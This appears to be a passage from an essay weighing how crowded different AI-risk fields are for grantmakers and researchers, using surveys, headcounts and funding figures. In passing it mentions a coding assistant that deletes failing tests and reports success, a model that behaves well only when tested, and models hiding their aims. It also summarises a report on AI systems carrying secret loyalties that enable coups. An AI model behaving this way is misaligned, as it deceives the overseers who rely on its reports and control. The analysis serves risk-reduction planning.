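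O'Brien and colleagues invited many lead authors of important papers in the areas on the list, and asked the experts to rate only areas they knew well. Some experts were probably rating the case for funding their own field. The answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether this affected the results.

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involve testing models for dangerous abilities. These tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results, for example by delaying a release, and the survey did not cover how likely that is. One expert worried that research on forecasting new abilities could also help developers build more capable models, which might cancel out the benefit.

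The survey can help the officer choose between technical projects on misalignment and on misuse. It doesn't help with the application about concentration of power, because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and policy work. The answers are also almost two years old. The experts predicted what money would achieve between early 2025 and early 2027, and much of that money has now been spent or withheld.

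### Estimates that depend on a named policy

A better survey for the officer's purposes would combine the two designs. It would name one measure, such as compulsory outside audits of AI companies, and tell experts what it costs and what other measures to assume. Experts would then estimate the chance of catastrophe from each risk with and without the measure. They would be imagining roughly the same situation, and an analyst could divide the reduction in risk by the cost. Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study to rate individual mitigations for effectiveness and tractability.

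Such a survey would be much more useful for evaluating large policies than single grants. With about 80 experts, the estimate for power centralization has a confidence interval almost 13 percentage points wide. Asking the same people about both scenarios would narrow the uncertainty in the difference, and a policy that removed five points might show up clearly. A $10 million grant might remove a tenth of a point or half a point, and experts who think in steps of five or ten points can't report a change that small.

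## Counts of the people and money working on each AI risk

Crowdedness should be easier to estimate than the effect of a grant, because it only requires counting people and dollars. Several analysts have done this for AI safety, a loose name for all work on reducing the dangers of AI. Their totals show fairly well how fast the field is growing, but are much less useful to the foundation officer, who needs separate figures for misalignment, misuse and power concentration.

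### People

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers make one) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

To get these numbers, McAleese listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many staff worked on safety. Insiders soon corrected some of the guesses. McAleese had put ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a member of the center put it at 18. McAleese had put 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from very advanced AI. Errors like these partly cancel out, but omissions only lower the total, and the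 lists leave out several Chinese groups and anyone who works on safety at an organisation that doesn't use the word "safety". One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

The largest omission is probably inside the AI companies. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but included only teams that work solely on safety, which leaves out people who spend some of their time on it. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November 2026, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 5% of them worked on safety, that would be 265 people, enough to raise the technical total by more than a third.

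The growth rates are rough too. McAleese fitted curves in which technical staff grow by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. The headline figures for 2022 and 2025 imply faster growth, 26% for technical staff and 71% for other staff, partly because McAleese has since found organisations that the earlier lists missed. The curves also count each organisation at its present size from its first year, so Google DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the early years and makes growth look too slow. The field probably doubles every three or four years, and perhaps faster.

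The only figure for power concentration is an informal one from 80,000 Hours, which says a few dozen people work on it, and even fewer full time. McAleese's technical list gives some support to this. Its only category close to the subject is "lock-in risk research", with one organisation and two people. But 80,000 Hours counted people and McAleese counted full-time equivalents, so dividing one figure by the other makes power concentration look more crowded than it is.

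### Conference papers

Counting papers avoids having to decide who belongs to the field. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It classed 2,328 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which does not yet include that year's NeurIPS. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics, which the table groups together. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of which risk each group mainly concerns, and was not part of the classification.

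| Topic | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models, red-teaming (looking for ways to make a model misbehave) and safeguards | 783 | Mostly misuse |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | Either |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | Mostly misalignment |
| Overseeing models that outperform their supervisors | 164 | Misalignment |
| Testing for dangerous abilities, and monitoring | 108 | Either |
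| Deception, control, theory of agents, and deliberately misaligned test models | 75 | Misalignment |
| Systems of several AI agents | 45 | Either |
| Policy, governance and strategy | 34 | Any |
| Biological risk | 3 | Misuse |
| Welfare of AI systems | 2 | None of the three |

Misalignment has 1.7 times as many papers as misuse if interpretability counts as work on misalignment, and slightly fewer than misuse if it does not. Even clearly labelled topics can include work on both risks, because training a model to behave as intended includes training it to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. None of the 17 topics is power concentration, but lawyers and political scientists who study it would rarely publish at these conferences.

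A topic with few papers is not necessarily neglected. Only nine papers concern the control of models that their developers do not trust, but much safety work comes out as preprints, reports and blog posts. Control also receives substantial funding, as the grants below show.

The papers support the suspicion that headcounts are too low. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available, about 600 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 out of 954 did. Most of the authors therefore seem to work outside the organisations that a count of the AI safety field would normally include. Many of their papers may have little to do with catastrophes, so the right correction to the headcount could be anywhere from zero to very large.

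### Money

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Others | about $30m | about $50m |
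| Total | about $550m | about $1,800m |

Several entries are guesses, such as the Longview figure for 2026, which doubles what the organisation moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to each other. The largest entry is consistent with Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which reports $168 million for AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

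Money has therefore more than tripled in a year, while the number of people has probably grown by about a quarter. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in 2026 would be worth about a third of what it was worth in 2025, and the next person's work about a fifth less. The officer and the graduate student should therefore reach different conclusions about how crowded the same field is.

The fall may be less steep in practice. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and it judged, in an assessment of its own grants, that each dollar was doing about as much good as before. Some of the new money goes to things other than extra people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. It also recently recommended over $70 million across two years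 for Redwood Research, which pioneered work on control and where McAleese had counted ten people.

The value of a dollar also depends on who gives it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder. One reason it gives is that Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Another is that many organisations do not want to depend on a single donor, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Coefficient Giving adds that an independent donor might notice opportunities it has missed, and admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants.

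Its last explanation, that the field is underfunded relative to the risk, does not fit, because underfunding would raise the value of a Good Ventures dollar as much as anybody else's. The multiplier is a belief with no published calculation behind it, and it dates from October 2025, before the large increases. Still, Coefficient Giving has little reason to understate the value of its own funder's grants, and the two reasons about scope and independence are plausible. If the multiplier is roughly right, the officer's status as an outsider matters about as much as the fivefold gap between the two hypothetical grants at the start of the comparison.

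The same page estimates that climate philanthropy was $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, about the same as the bulletin's figure for 2025. But the largest funder more than doubled its giving between those years, so the two sources must be counting different things.

### Too few people to give the money away

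The funders in the bulletin have 109 staff in total, or one for every $16 million they expect to give in 2026. A Coefficient Giving staff member writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When a post stays empty, the staff member writes, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander found this puzzling and named five organisations, including the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. The reply gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, have found a use for more money only after its last grant, or be waiting in the queue. Its next project might also be worthwhile but below the funder's standard.

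An outside donor can do a lot for a group that needs independent money. Funding a project that fell below other funders' standard does less good, and funding one already in the queue mostly gets it the money sooner. The field's total funding is the same in all three cases. If a field has too much money and too few people to spend it well, that is a reason for a student to enter it, at least if they could do the work that too few people can do.

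### Donations that have not arrived yet

Crowdedness includes effort that will soon go into a problem, and a lot of money may be coming. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity, and that the company would add about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95 each. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though the pledges are not binding.

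The money a field will receive later affects the value of giving now. If new donors are about to fund every strong project in a field, a gift that arrives after them pays for a weaker one. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman gives an example in which $100,000 would increase funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year. With logarithmic returns, giving this year does about nine times as much good. Kaufman regrets not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began to support it.

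The calculation is only as accurate as the funding forecast. Suppose funding is equally likely to rise ninefold next year or stay the same. A dollar next year would then be worth either a ninth as much as a dollar today or the same amount, for an average of 56%. Someone who used the average funding level, five times today's, would get 20% and think spending now was much more urgent than the odds justify.

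Both the amount and the date are uncertain. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold charitable money with no deadline for paying it out. Much of the giving will go to other causes. Pollard describes charities for poor households and wild animals preparing for the same windfall. If 5% of the employee pledges and matches went to AI safety over ten years, they would add $380 million a year, about a fifth of the expected total for 2026. If 20% went to AI safety over five years, they would add about $3 billion a year, giving the field well over twice as much money as it has now. No public information makes either scenario more likely than the other.

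Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an earlier case in which charities relied on promised grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects because of that money, and after the collapse more people were competing for the old level of funding.

Research fellowships in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Nobody knows how many of them will find jobs in the field. Since nearly all of these programmes train researchers, technical research will probably get crowded faster than the 21% curve, even without counting work that future AI systems may do.

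### Research and political advocacy

Some donors conclude that technical research will run out of useful ways to spend money before political advocacy does, so money should go to advocacy instead. They argue that research can reduce risk only if companies adopt it, and that without legislation they may not. The AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the top-spending AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. Part of the gap is due to American law. Charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts may do only a little lobbying, private foundations face even tighter limits, and groups that lobby freely can't offer donors a deduction.

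Transformer gives another reason to expect the new money to widen the gap. In its view, Anthropic staff are likely to support groups that evaluate models or research alignment, and unlikely to support PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want much stronger limits on the industry.

McAleese's list supports the claim that few people do this work. It includes almost as many people in policy and governance as in technical research, but only 79 of the policy and governance people are at organisations McAleese classes as advocacy. The ratio of researchers to advocates is therefore about 8 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 for technical to non-technical staff.

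Critics reply that an organisation's legal form doesn't reliably show what work it does. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both campaign while remaining charities, and most campaigning charities are short of money too. Large funders also support more policy work than a quick search of their grant lists suggests. One search found three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but a commenter named at least four more worth over $1 million each. Donors also struggle to tell which lobbyists are effective, because much of their work happens in private.

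The comparison with industry lobbying is weaker than it looks because it sets a whole industry's budget against a single group's, and the figure for that group is out of date. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. That is nearly 130 times the $310,000 in that comparison. The remaining opportunities for donors are more likely to be with groups that an AI company and its staff would not want to fund. But a group's lack of money is a good sign only if donors dislike its aims, not if they doubt it will succeed.

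An American donor in the top tax bracket with an income of $5 million pays about $659,000 for a $1 million gift to a charity, after the federal deduction. Money spent on lobbying gets no such deduction, so lobbying has to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar to match the gift. The officer may be unable to use the argument at all if the foundation is a private one.

### How a ratio of ten to one can vanish

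The number of people and amount of money can differ more within a field than between fields. Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety for a decade, writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the useful activities it can think of have no significant project behind them. Its examples include AI policy in countries that get little attention and software to protect AI companies from intruders. A project in one of these areas may be neglected even if its category is crowded.

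The categories themselves make these counts hard to interpret. The 100 people McAleese lists under "evals" all work at METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, and an evaluation may test whether a model deceives its supervisors or whether it could help somebody build a weapon. McAleese lists only 21 people under "AI security", but every large bank and hospital employs security staff who defend against AI-assisted attacks, among others. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants ($65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million by early September 2026) separately from AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation puts biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people into one programme. Whether misuse looks neglected therefore depends a good deal on whose figures one uses.

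Power concentration is the clearest example of the problem. Suppose that 400 of the 604 technical staff work mainly on misalignment and that "a few dozen" means 40. The 400, the 40 and the adjustments in the table are all invented.

| Who counts | Misalignment | Power concentration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 400 | 40 | 10 to 1 |
| Full-time equivalents in both fields | 400 | 20 | 20 to 1 |
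| Also researchers whom the lists missed | 800 | 40 | 20 to 1 |
| 100 model auditors, counted in both fields | 400 | 140 | 3 to 1 |
| 4,000 lawyers, officials and academics who work on checks to power | 400 | 4,040 | 1 to 10 |

If the two risks were equally large and tractable, one more person would do 20 times as much good working on power concentration as on the other risk according to one of these counts, and a tenth as much according to another.

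Each definition has some justification. 80,000 Hours itself says that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general. The auditors should be counted under both risks because alignment audits reduce both. Counting the 4,000 as full members of the field is harder to justify, since a competition lawyer who breaks up cement cartels does little to prevent an AI-enabled coup. If each of them did 1% as much as a specialist to reduce that risk, they would add the equivalent of 40 specialists, and the ratio would be 5 to 1.

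The headcount also has to cover the same risk as the size estimate the officer is using. Saeri and colleagues' 18% for power centralization also covers inequality, which tax officials and competition lawyers work on full-time. Combining that 18% with a headcount of a few dozen would make power concentration look far more neglected than it is under either the broad or the narrow definition.

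## Estimates of what would happen without the extra effort

A headcount covers only the people who work on a risk today. To apply the marginal rule, the foundation officer also needs to estimate how much effort will arrive later without the grant. Some researchers expect AI systems to supply most of it, and companies, other job applicants and other donors will supply some too. AI developers make a similar guess about harm when they argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because rivals offer the same thing.

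### Leaving questions for later AI systems

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people who work on AI strategy should put off questions that later AI systems could answer in time, even when those questions matter more than the ones they take up instead. There are more open questions than people to work on them, and at some point AI systems, along with more human attention, will enormously expand the capacity for this research. The researchers focus on the period before that capacity reaches 100 times its present level, which they guess will last about five years but could last anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

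With logarithmic returns, it could be better to leave some questions for later. If AI systems make the total work on a question 100 times larger by the time somebody needs the answer, a year of the graduate student's time adds about a hundredth of what it would have added without them. A question that somebody must settle next year won't get that extra work from AI systems. The student should therefore choose it over a later question that is ten times as important, because the year would still do ten times as much good on the urgent question.

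This conflicts with a common way of using the three-factor framework. The Forethought researchers say that a general argument that an area is important and has historically been neglected is not enough to justify working on it now. A count of today's researchers leaves out the AI researchers still to come.

Misalignment, misuse and power concentration each have early and late parts, so none of them comes first as a whole. On misalignment, the Forethought researchers would postpone much of the work on superintelligent systems but keep working on whether the systems of the next few years can be trusted, since those systems will have to do the postponed research. On power concentration, they think guarding against coups that could happen soon may be important, but they see little case for working directly on coups that would need much stronger AI. They are unsure whether AI-assisted biological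 attacks will become a severe danger in the early period. Even when a question can wait, they often recommend a small first attempt, in case they are wrong about the timing.

A commenter on the post objected that the hundredfold discount assumes AI help is certain. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do 100 times as much work on a question in time, and a 50% chance that they will do nothing useful, work done now keeps about half its value. The table shows the results for other probabilities.

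| Chance that AI does 100 times as much work in time | Value that work done now keeps | Value falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50 |

The reader concluded that timing should be one factor in the choice but shouldn't rule anything out by itself. It isn't rare for the best project on a late question to be more than twice as good as the best project on an early one, and in that case a 50% chance of AI help isn't enough reason to switch to the early one. If a whole research community's work has logarithmic returns, a question with a 50% chance of AI help should get half as much total work as an equally important question with no chance of it, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

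AI might not help in time. The fastest progress might happen inside one company that does not work on the question, or AI systems might become good at engineering long before they are good at philosophy. People might also need the answer early so they have time to persuade others.

One of the Forethought researchers accepted the arithmetic but had two doubts about how the reader used it. First, work on a late question matters mostly in worlds where AI help does not come, and those worlds probably look significantly worse. The researcher thought a year of work might do either more or less good there than in an average world. If it did five times as much good, the roughly tenfold cut at a 90% chance of AI help would shrink to about twofold. Second, people might be able to make AI help more likely to arrive.

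The researcher also doubted the reader's claim that it is hard to be more than 90% sure of AI help. The researcher drew a comparison with people before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be able to think much harder about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The reader still thought that only a few questions would warrant more than 90% confidence.

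This estimate matters a lot because raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the value of work done now by another factor of five. The reader's caution seems right for power concentration. A small group using AI to seize power would have strong reason to keep the best systems to itself, so the people trying to stop it could not count on AI help.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Evidence from late 2026 is consistent with almost any date in Forethought's range. When Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and an internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate.

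A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI help has offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred. The index is better evidence than the interview, though, because it measures the rate of progress.

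By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's experience suggests that AI can write a high share of a company's code without any visible acceleration. Scientists and founders from the major Western labs have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress.

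*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately measured one research skill, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Models proposed experiments on eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. The study also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

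That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace held, the best model would be 100 times as efficient as the experts in about 16 months. At the pace before December 2025, when efficiency doubled every 14 months, it would take more than six years. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

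A hundredfold gain on these tasks would not be a hundredfold gain in research on AI strategy. The tasks had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. Neither the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' submissions contained a newly invented component, so the lack of new components may reflect the tasks more than the models.

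The difference between work that has a quick score and work that has none affects the choice between risks. Somebody can check within minutes whether a model resists a set of hostile prompts, and AI systems are already good at improving a score like that. No score tells a researcher whether a new constitutional check would stop a coup. AI may therefore reduce the value of today's technical research well before it reduces the value of today's work on power concentration. (The hardest part of misalignment, finding out whether a very capable system is hiding its aims, has no quick score either.)

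### Preparations that take years

Strategy research is almost entirely thinking. Another reader of the Forethought post pointed out that other kinds of preparation need more than thought and face delays that AI may not remove. The reader's main example was monitoring for diseases and building defences against them. Postponing such preparation looks risky, especially if the later stages of AI development go fast.

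Suppose a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater takes one year to design and three years to fund, build and staff. Suppose also that in two years an AI system will arrive that can design it almost instantly. A government that starts now will have its network in four years. One that waits for the AI will have it in five, because it waits two years to save one year of design.

A smaller misuse risk can take priority over a larger misalignment risk if the misuse project involves slow construction and the misalignment project is research that AI could soon do. The need to build coalitions would also favor some work on power concentration. Someone who waits for AI to draft a perfect law on military AI may find that the legislators who would have voted for it have left office.

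Lead time is a reason to start early only on the slow part, which is building the wastewater sampling network. The software that analyses the samples can wait until the network is nearly finished, and by then AI may write it for very little money.

### Companies, job applicants and other donors

AI companies have a commercial reason to fix some faults but not others. A customer whose coding assistant deletes failing tests and reports success will complain, so the company will probably work on the problem without a grant. It has less reason to look for faults that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The victims of misuse are usually not customers, so the pressure to prevent it has to come from courts, regulators or bad publicity. A head of state who bought military AI that was loyal to them personally would have no reason to complain.

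A grant to fix a fault that a company would fix anyway can still get it fixed sooner. Suppose the fault adds 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk each year, and a grant would get it fixed in one year. If the company would have fixed it in two years, the grant removes 0.1 points. If nobody would otherwise have fixed it for ten years, the same grant removes 0.9 points.

The student's baseline is what would happen if the next applicant got the job. Suppose the student would do ten units of useful work a year in a post on misalignment and the runner-up would do eight. If the runner-up would leave the field after being turned down, hiring the student adds two units. If the runner-up would do five units in another post that would otherwise stay empty, hiring the student adds seven. Suppose also that nobody else suitable has applied for a post on power concentration, where the student would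 do six units. Taking that post adds all six, so the student should choose it if the runner-up would leave the field, but not if the runner-up would fill the empty post.

Strong runners-up are probably more common in technical research, since most of the 2,000 or more people finishing AI safety fellowships in 2026 trained for it. But hardly anyone has measured what happens to runners-up. One audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. The programmes that mentioned what participants would have done otherwise had simply asked them.

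Donors also react to one another. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, used data on more than 8,000 charities and found that a government grant reduced other donations by about three quarters of its value, mainly because charities with a grant did less fundraising. If the officer's $10 million had the same effect, it would raise a charity's budget by only about $2.5 million. AI safety has a few large funders who watch each other closely, so the figure there could be quite different. A gift could even attract more money, since Coefficient Giving thinks that a dollar from an outside donor can sometimes let its main funder add about a dollar more. The officer's gift would then add $20 million instead of $2.5 million, an eightfold difference that is larger than the fivefold gap between the officer's first two grants.

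The officer should also ask where the displaced money goes. Suppose the officer gives $10 million to misalignment, and a larger funder responds by moving $6 million of its own from misalignment to biosecurity. The officer has in effect given $4 million to misalignment and $6 million to biosecurity. If the extra biosecurity grants do half as much good per dollar as misalignment grants, the gift does as much good as adding $7 million to misalignment spending would if no other funder reacted. If they do more good per dollar, the gift does more good than adding the full $10 million would.

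### Developers who point to their rivals

AI developers use baselines to judge the harm their own models might do. xAI considers biology the area of highest concern for Grok 4, which outperformed human experts on its tests. Yet the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) rates xAI's models as generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use, because of "strong existing nonproliferation and counterproliferation regimes". This rating depends on governments keeping those controls in place, much as some environmental hazards look small only because existing programmes control them.

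OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevented OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still let it lower its safeguards as the least careful developer lowered its own.

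David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, argues against this kind of reasoning in *marginal risk is bs*. Krueger imagines a biology laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and says this would not be acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless. Krueger also argues that the marginal risk cannot be tiny, because there are only three to ten frontier developers and each one's share should be between a third and a tenth of the total. In Krueger's view, dividing a risk of human extinction by three or ten is unlikely to make it acceptable.

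A commenter showed that the share can be much smaller. In the commenter's example, each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first developer to build one decides the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is aligned well enough to be safe.

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points added by the last developer |
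|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds about a thirtieth of the total risk. Krueger conceded the point and added a footnote saying that the original estimate was too high, because one catastrophe is enough and because developers use similar technology, so their systems are likely to be safe or unsafe together. But more developers may mean fiercer competition and more risk-taking, which would raise the estimate. Krueger's simple division works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would account for 0.98 percentage points of the 2.97% total, or about a third.

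The commenter called the example a terrible scenario and agreed that the calculation ignores coordination. If only the third developer stops, the risk falls by 2.88 points, but if all three stop, it falls by 89.28. A grant that gets one company to stop would therefore achieve little, while a treaty or law that binds all three could remove almost the whole risk. The officer has to work out whose behavior a project could change before deciding what to hold fixed.

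Krueger also objects that a developer can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, together they raise it by about 10%, though each can say its own increase was small.

Rivals also affect how much one company's safety work achieves, and the effect differs for misuse and misalignment. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can pick the least guarded of several equally capable models, so better safeguards at one company may just send the criminal to another. Each company's misaligned models add their own risk, so fixing one company's models removes that company's share, at least while each share is small. If the officer could fund work at only one company, this would favor alignment over safeguards against misuse, even if misuse were the somewhat larger risk. The exception is a company whose models are well ahead of the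 rest, because criminals have no equally capable alternative until rivals catch up.

### What would count as evidence

A funder can estimate what would have happened without a grant by looking at similar projects that did not get one. The officer could track applications the foundation narrowly rejected. If eight out of ten rejected misuse projects found money elsewhere within a year, and only two out of ten power concentration projects did, the officer would have a rough replacement rate for each field. These rates would probably be too low for the projects the foundation accepted, since those were better and would have found other money more easily.

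A funder's sudden withdrawal gives a cleaner comparison, because it affects good and bad projects alike. After FTX collapsed in 2022, for example, a list of which AI safety projects survived and who paid for them would show how often other donors step in. The field has much more money now, so the results may not apply today.

Written forecasts can help a grant officer estimate which faults companies would fix without outside money. The officer could predict that a company will repair a particular fault by a certain date, leave the fault alone, and check. After thirty such predictions, the officer would know how far to trust the next one. Applicants' own estimates are much less reliable, because an applicant gains by saying the project will end without the grant.

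Researchers could test the case for waiting for AI on strategy questions that experts have recently answered. They would give AI systems a question without access to the experts' answer, then ask other experts to judge both answers without knowing which is which. Repeating this every few months would show how AI performance is changing on the kind of work that Forethought wants to postpone, which *TasteVal* does not measure.

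An outside tester can check a developer's claim that its rivals' models have the same abilities by running the same dangerous tasks on each company's model. It is harder to find out whether criminals would switch models, though companies could pool records of the accounts they ban and look for the same people on each other's services.

When none of this evidence exists, the officer can still work out how wrong the baseline would have to be to change the decision. In the first pair of grants, the smaller risk's project was the better choice until the chance that another donor would pay for it reached 80%. An officer who is confident that the chance is between 20% and 60% does not need a better estimate.

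## Two disputed cases for putting a smaller risk first

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks an AI takeover would be a bigger problem than a coup by people who control AI, but that one more person would do more good working to prevent coups, because so few people work on that. The officer could also fund defence against engineered pandemics. In 2020 Toby Ord estimated that this risk was about a third as large as the risk from unaligned AI. Critics of each case question how bad the smaller risk is, how far extra money would reduce it, or whether reducing it would make a larger risk worse.

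### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Anyone who wants to stage a coup today needs other people's help. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups usually work. The plotters capture a radio station and a few important buildings, then announce that the army supports them. Soldiers who dislike the new leader keep quiet because everyone else seems to have accepted the change, so a small part of an army can prevail over the rest. Mature democracies rarely have military coups. American soldiers, for example, are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too.

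Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI systems that surpass top human experts could make supporters unnecessary. In one, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out illegal orders.

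Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build systems that appear to serve the public but really serve the head of the company. Each generation of systems could pass this loyalty to the next until some were running military equipment. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into other people's military robots or plan a political campaign.

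Davidson thinks openly loyal military robots alone would be enough for a coup, because a head of state who had them would not need a brilliant AI adviser to work out what to do next. Control of only a tenth of the military's systems might be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access to the best AI systems would be enough without a loyal army.

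Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. They also say that auditors should have access to a model's training data and code to look for such loyalties, and that a company's security measures should apply even to its most senior executives. Companies should tell outsiders what their systems can do and share the most powerful ones with several independent groups. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

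They believe these measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts now. That is an optimistic view of tractability, since they also expect that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures. They argue that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that the software enforces, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

### Whether neglect makes up for a smaller harm

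When the report came out, Davidson argued that work on AI-enabled coups would be worthwhile even if a coup were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because the work is so neglected. Suppose a coup is a tenth as bad, and the two are equally likely and equally tractable. Under logarithmic returns, the next person should choose coups if fewer than a tenth as many people work on them as on takeover.

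Whether that is true depends on who counts as working on each risk. In the illustrative headcounts, the ratio of people working on misalignment to people working on power concentration ranged from 20 to 1 down to 1 to 10. At 20 to 1, the next person does twice as much good working on coups as on misalignment. At 3 to 1, the ratio when model auditors are included in both fields, that person does less than a third as much good working on coups as on misalignment.

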